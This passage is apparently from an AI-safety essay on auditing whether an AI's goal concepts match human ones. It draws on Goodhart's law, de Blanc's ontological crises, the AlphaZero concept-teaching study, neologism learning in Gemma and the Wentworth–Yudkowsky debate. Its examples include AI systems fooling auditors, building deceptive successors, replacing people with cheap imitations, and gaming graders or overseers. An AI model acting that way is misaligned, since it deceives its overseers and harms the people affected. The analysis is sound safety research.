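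The auditor can do much better by searching for high-scoring plans, as the planner does. In this example, generating 10,000 plans and inspecting the one with the highest score would almost always reveal the problem. But the auditor's search has to be about as strong as the system's, and the auditor has to recognise the imitations, so a plan that scores well because it fools people would pass the inspection.

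Real errors needn't cluster at the top of the scale as they do here. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error, and examine what happens to G as a system selects for higher values of M.

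If the goal G and the error ξ are both normally distributed and G varies more, G keeps rising as M rises. For example, if ξ is unrelated to G and has a quarter of its variance, G rises on average by about 0.8 for each unit of M. The correlation between M and G still falls towards zero among the highest-scoring cases, so a weak correlation there doesn't prove that optimisation is harmful.

In another of their examples, very large errors are much more common than very large values of G, and they tend to occur where G is low. The average G then falls towards zero as M rises. With one choice of parameters, doubling the required M cuts G to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to trained AI systems. It argues that errors enter at two points, because the training objective is at best a proxy for what people want and the trained system doesn't fully satisfy even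 that objective.

An auditor therefore needs to know how large the rare errors are and whether they occur where the concept scores highest. Ordinary cases provide almost no information about either. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring these distributions in real applications and suggest combining several measures of the same goal. In the invented example, suppose two concepts each had exceptions in 0.1% of plans, the exceptions were independent, and the system used the lower score. The risk with 1,000 plans would fall from 63% to 0.1%. But concepts learned from similar data would probably share many of their exceptions.

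Developers could also ask for less optimisation. A reader of *Take 4* argued that natural concepts need only be good enough for a system to finish a limited technical task without strange side effects and then shut down. In the table, comparing ten plans gives most of the available benefit at a 1% risk. The auditor would then have to check both what the system searches for and how hard it searches.

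### When the system learns something new

An audit describes a system's concepts at one moment, and later learning may replace them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer know which states meet its goal.

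De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one, then scoring that distribution with the old goal. A computer searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation matched each end to the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The goal carried over as hoped, with only the right-hand end scoring 1.

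Other goals would translate less well. If the agent's goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same translation would give that position a score of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, even though nobody had decided that the middle was half as good. This could matter a lot for a concept like "human". If a system with the goal of maximizing the number of people counted a digital imitation as half a person, it could raise its score by replacing each person with three imitations.

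De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers defining goals by what the agent observes, since observations keep their meaning when the agent's model changes, but he rejects this because the agent might manipulate whatever produces the observations. This suggests a further problem for the vault. "The footage shows a diamond" keeps its meaning more easily than "the diamond is there" when the model changes, so a system that learns a great deal may be more likely to keep the concept about the footage, which is nearly identical but wrong.

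There are two reasons to expect less trouble. First, if a concept is a natural latent and the new model explains the same observations, the new model still determines it, within the error bounds given earlier. The auditor could then hope to find the concept again, but would have to check that the pointer had moved with it. Second, most values don't depend on any single concept. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still wants to protect their family. This second reason is less reassuring for a system whose whole goal is a pointer to one concept.

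Changes also occur when one system helps to design the next. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth worries that small errors in a goal could grow with each generation. For instance, a system that tries to look as if it is doing what people want would design a successor better at deceiving them. He expects this risk to be much smaller for a system that pursues a basically correct concept of human values than for one that pursues an approximation. He would like a method for translating such a concept into new systems.

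Auditors could save their test cases and rerun them after every update with little compute. But old cases can't cover new distinctions. If the system's concept of a human splits into five kinds, the pointer could refer to any of 31 combinations of them, so the auditor needs at least one new test for each kind. Someone also has to notice the split, perhaps by comparing the system's features before and after the update. If a system keeps learning while in use, there is no obvious time to run this check, so its developers would have to pause the learning or rely on an audit of an earlier version.

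## What does the check cost when people lack the concept?

The problems so far arise even when people have a concept close to the system's. But a system that understands part of the world better than people do may have a goal that refers to something nobody has a concept of. The auditor can't recognise what the goal refers to, so how much work the check takes depends on how people could come to understand that thing.

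The check takes the least effort if people can learn the concept from examples, as someone who has never seen snow would soon learn to recognise it in a snowy place. If examples aren't enough, someone may still be able to define the concept in familiar terms, though perhaps only at great length. The check takes the most effort when the definition relies on other unfamiliar concepts, because people have to learn those first.

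### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples comes from AlphaZero, a chess program trained by playing against itself, in which McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

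They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations that helps to explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. AlphaZero's search compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers took the sequence it chose and some that it rejected, and looked for directions that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen sequence and the rejected one. In other words, the chosen plan has at least as much of the concept all the way through. Among the directions that fit, the researchers favoured those that involve few units. They could also reverse the inequality to find things that AlphaZero's plans avoid. The method needs no labels, so unlike a probe it can find a concept that nobody has thought of.

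The researchers looked for new concepts where they seemed most likely to appear. They used positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since a concept that explains the difference probably appeared late in training. They also concentrated on two late layers of the network, where activations varied more across AlphaZero's own games than across grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games.

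Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them first for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. In the results they show, students learned much more from these positions than from random ones out of AlphaZero's games. For novelty, the researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

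The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. Schut and colleagues link the 97.6% to their choice of student, which had to agree with AlphaZero in fewer than a fifth of the positions, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach. But the filter does remove concepts that can't be taught, at least to another network, and those would cause an auditor the most trouble. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of a machine's new concepts, but not what share.

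The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the study's first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts.

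| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the study's 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

This is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, with four players and a few puzzles per concept. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, which the researchers consider possible but less likely for people who search for hidden ideas professionally. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because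 only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned that move in their comments but chose another.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The detour matters because in one line of play White later gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces, a sacrifice that works if the pawn has moved and otherwise loses. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

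Even so, the researchers struggled to say what the concept was. They described it as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but warned that this description might be incomplete. They also measured how it related to concepts with human names, and found links to "space" and "recapture". Such links begin to define the concept in familiar terms, but nobody could use them to find AlphaZero's moves.

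An auditor would need to understand a concept better than the grandmasters did. The grandmasters could often find a move that fitted a concept, but an auditor has to know what the concept covers in unusual cases and whether pursuing it would be good. Chess also made the teaching easier, because the players were experts who already shared AlphaZero's aim of winning and were learning concepts that served it. An auditor would have to learn a concept that is itself the AI's goal.

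### New words for machine concepts

Because the researchers taught the concepts with puzzles, they didn't have to describe them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will also need new words for these concepts. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description is long enough. But if there were no word for "house", people would have to explain the idea every time it came up, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

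They also think a new word helps keep people from mistaking a network's concept for a human one. OpenAI researchers once found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers of that name could easily assume that the unit tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. If it had a new name, they would be more likely to remember that it probably differs in ways no one has discovered yet. An auditor who gave every unverified concept a new name would be treating "none of our concepts" as the default answer.

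In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, until requests using it produced the right behaviour, such as replying in a single sentence or flattering the user. Across seven concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples.

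The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. Although it had never seen a definition, it described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete or coherent ones. To test such a description, they replaced the word in the prompt with it and checked whether the behaviour followed. A stronger model combined Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one description per word, and these descriptions moved behaviour 83% of the way on average. The best single synonym for each word moved it only 39% of the way on average.

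Some synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

The test shows only that a description has the right effect on a model, so an auditor could still misunderstand it. An auditor who learned that a system's goal was "lack" would probably think of scarcity, not brevity. It would be safer to also give the description to people and see whether they can predict which cases the system will count as fitting it.

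Most of the concepts in these experiments already had ordinary names, but two did not. In the earlier study, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. The word therefore meant a good answer by the model's own scoring. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for an extremely good answer in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for an extremely "not good" one. In one case, the first request led to an effusive recipe and the second to a refusal, which gives people some idea of what the model scores highly.

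The later study's other unusual word stood for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property in a sentence but can't recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the researchers used the new word, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt. So a model can learn a concept from examples even when a person reading them probably couldn't. An auditor would need an instrument to detect such a concept.

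People still have to learn the concept behind a new word, but the word then makes the concept easy to refer to. This helps most when other definitions depend on the concept.

### Definitions that rest on other unfamiliar concepts

To explain a credit default swap to a medieval farmer, you would first have to explain bonds, and before that probably companies. A machine's concept could have many more layers of prerequisites.

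The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of how the cost grows. In that example, people defined one unfamiliar concept by combining 500 familiar ones, which took about 10,000 bits. Now suppose that 5 of the 500 ingredients are unfamiliar as well. Each of these needs its own definition with 500 ingredients, 5 of them unfamiliar, and so on down to a last layer that uses only familiar concepts. With L layers, the number of concepts to learn is

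1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5^(L−1)

and each one costs another 10,000 bits. Suppose also that people have a 99% chance of learning each concept correctly, independently of the others.

| Layers of unfamiliar concepts | Concepts to learn | Bits | Chance of learning all of them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 6 | 60,000 | 94% |
| 3 | 31 | 310,000 | 73% |
| 4 | 156 | 1.6 million | 21% |
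| 5 | 781 | 7.8 million | 0.04% |

Identifying a shared concept takes 20 bits in the same example. Learning time is a bigger problem than the number of bits, since even 7.8 million bits fit in a file of about a megabyte. If each concept took a day to learn, the concepts in the last row would take three years of full-time study. Mistakes also build up, and some could change what the goal covers in the rare cases that a planner seeks out.

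The result depends heavily on how many unfamiliar ingredients a typical definition has. With ten instead of five, the last row would contain 11,111 concepts, and with only one, it would contain five. If definitions had fewer than one on average, most chains would soon end. So an auditor could roughly estimate how much work the check would take by trying to define a few of the system's concepts and counting the unfamiliar ingredients in each definition.

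The table also assumes that no two definitions share an unfamiliar concept, which is probably too pessimistic. Physics students learn what energy is once and then use it in every later topic. If all the definitions drew on the same 50 unfamiliar concepts, the total would never exceed about 500,000 bits, however many layers there were, and the chance of learning everything correctly would be about 61%. New words would be most useful for concepts that many definitions share.

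Some definitions may be circular. In Newtonian mechanics, force is what accelerates a mass, and mass is what resists a force. Students can't fully learn either idea before the other, so they learn both together by working through examples. Unfamiliar concepts that depend on one another could require the same approach, and an auditor would need good examples for the whole group.

AI assistants could do much of the explaining, but the auditor would have to know that the explanations were accurate and not just convincing. This is the same problem as in the diamond and camera example.

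People can sometimes trust a result without understanding how a machine reached it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a short statement that uses concepts mathematicians share. If an AI system proves it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, mathematicians need only make sure that the statement means what it should. The computer can check the rest, even if the proof runs to millions of lines that nobody reads. But if an AI's goal uses concepts people lack, they don't understand the statement of the goal. A computer might prove that a plan achieves it, but nobody would know whether it was worth achieving.

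### Do concepts get clearer and then stranger?

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah about when AI systems are likely to form goals that people can't understand. Hubinger notes that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Olah conjectured that as models become more capable, they get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to understand because, as in a linear regression, each input has one coefficient. Somewhat larger models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Stronger models have clearer concepts, as Olah found when he compared two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and the more advanced InceptionV1. He expected this improvement to continue up to about human level,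 after which concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

When an alien concept is clear, each case either fits it or doesn't, so an auditor can map out what it covers before anyone understands it. But when a concept is confused, more tests may only produce more contradictions.

More recent evidence only partly supports Olah's conjecture that concepts become clearer as models approach human level. In the studies described earlier, larger language models matched people better in naming colours and rating abstract words, but not always in sorting items into categories or in their associations with abstract words. These studies test the conjecture only indirectly, because they measured how closely models match people, which isn't quite what Olah meant by clarity.

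AlphaZero is the best test of what happens beyond human level, although only in chess. It has concepts that grandmasters lacked, as Olah's conjecture predicts. But it also has many human concepts, such as king safety and material, so it seems to have added new concepts without replacing the familiar ones. An auditor of such a system would find some concepts easy to understand and others very hard, and the system's goal might refer to a hard one.

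Strange concepts can also appear in models well below human level. Gemma's use of "lack" for brevity comes from a small model, far weaker than the best current systems. It may be one of the confused concepts that Olah expected in weak models, but a second model responded to it in the same way, which suggests some regularity behind it.

Anthropic's plain-language readouts suggest that English can still express at least some of what much stronger models represent. But because the readouts are always in English, they can't show how much gets lost. The variation in activations that they leave unexplained could contain concepts people lack, or just details too minor to mention.

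The conjecture also treats human level as a single point, but a system can be far better than people at chess and worse at something else. It may therefore have alien concepts in one subject and ordinary ones in another, so an auditor would need to compare its ability with people's in the subject its goal is about.

Hubinger suspected that the final drop comes from assuming an unaided person does the checking. He thought that if AI systems helped the overseer, understanding might keep improving or at least level off. In the invented example, this would mean that assistants help people learn new concepts about as fast as systems form them.

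### An AI that models the world as quantum fields

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how alien an advanced system's concepts will be. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this disagreement explains most of their other differences about AI. As he understands it, Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being right. If it is right, he thinks it entirely reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

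The world he describes includes something very close to the system meant to keep at least one human alive. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own alien concept of "humans", and would replace people with something that fitted the concept but took fewer resources. Better interpretability tools wouldn't help much, because no short and faithful translation would exist. In the more realistic version of the argument, a translation exists but is very long in the system's internal language, so engineers would need great precision to point the system at it.

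Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme than Wentworth's summary. He expects AI systems' concepts to match ours best when they only help to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI system might not share our concept of "easy to understand", because it might have nothing like effort and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. He also guessed that more of the disagreement is about whether current training methods can reliably point a system at any goal its builders intend, even if the system has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that guess, because his hopes don't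 depend on those methods.

One reader objected that a system has to predict people, and that people's behaviour depends on what they value. An efficient model of people should therefore include their values as fairly explicit variables, even if the system doesn't share them. If so, the system would have a concept of human values, but its own goal could still refer to something alien.

Another reader asked how a system could understand people without using their concepts. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answered with a toy example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people, in that some patterns in the fields behave exactly as people do, but the AI never uses the concept of a person. To give it a goal about people, someone would have to specify the goal in terms of fields. An auditor would have to translate in the other direction, starting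 from a goal written as patterns in fields, with no reference to people, cells or even atoms.

The reader replied that such an AI could hold conversations and pass physics exams, so it must be able to work with human concepts when it needs to. Wentworth answered that the AI could simulate the result of each sound its speaker could make, and choose the sounds that would achieve its goal. It could pass an exam by predicting what the grader would mark as correct. Good conversation would therefore be weak evidence of shared concepts.

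A third participant argued that the trouble would start when the AI had no overseer to predict. During training, the AI could learn what people approve of by modelling the people who give feedback. Without an overseer, "what the overseer would approve of" has to refer to something inside the AI's own model, which could be any pattern in the fields that happened to agree with the overseer during training. Another reader thought it should be possible to always have a person present, but this seems hard to arrange for a system that acts quickly or in many places at once.

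The example shows what a complete lack of shared concepts would look like, but it is a poor forecast. Wentworth said he doesn't expect strong AI to work this way, and no real system could compute the quantum fields of even a room. Real systems have to rely on summaries, as in his example of the forest. The more likely danger is a system that has ordinary concepts of electrons and trees, and perhaps of people, but unfamiliar ones for the things its goal depends on.

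### Would people reach the same concepts by themselves?

Thane Ruthenis is more optimistic, arguing in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could fully understand an advanced system's world model, and that this would be enough to align the system. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the system's concepts should make sense to people, because they are the ones people already use in familiar fields and would have reached themselves in new ones.

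Ruthenis also argues that an advanced system's world model must store its concepts in a consistent format, because many parts of the system have to use the model, including the planner and various habits that respond to particular situations. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once, instead of deciphering one feature at a time. If this is right, the effort needed to understand a system would grow much more slowly than the number of concepts it has.

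Ruthenis concedes that the evidence for a single, consistent world model is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A system that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Ruthenis thinks researchers may have missed such a model, or that it becomes useful only in more capable systems.

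A consistent format would also leave an auditor with much to learn. It would help the auditor find the concept in the goal slot and list its ingredients, but the auditor would still have to learn what any unfamiliar ingredients mean, just as a reader who knows the layout of a foreign dictionary can find a word quickly but still has to learn its meaning.

The claim about new fields also leaves out how long people would take. People have played chess for centuries, yet grandmasters still missed ideas that AlphaZero found within one training run. In Ruthenis's favour, the grandmasters seem to have picked up some of those ideas after seeing a few examples. People may be able to learn a concept long before they would have thought of it themselves. An auditor only needs to learn the concept, but someone still has to find good examples. The AlphaZero study did that only for concepts that had passed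 a teachability test.

Differences in purpose may also matter. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays differently partly because it assumes a perfect opponent, never tires and gains nothing by winning quickly. People often choose simpler positions to save energy or avoid mistakes. If such differences shape which concepts are worth having, people who explored a new field for their own purposes might never form the concepts that a tireless system would. They could still learn those concepts, but only once they knew which problems the system was trying to solve, which is part of what auditors are trying to find out.
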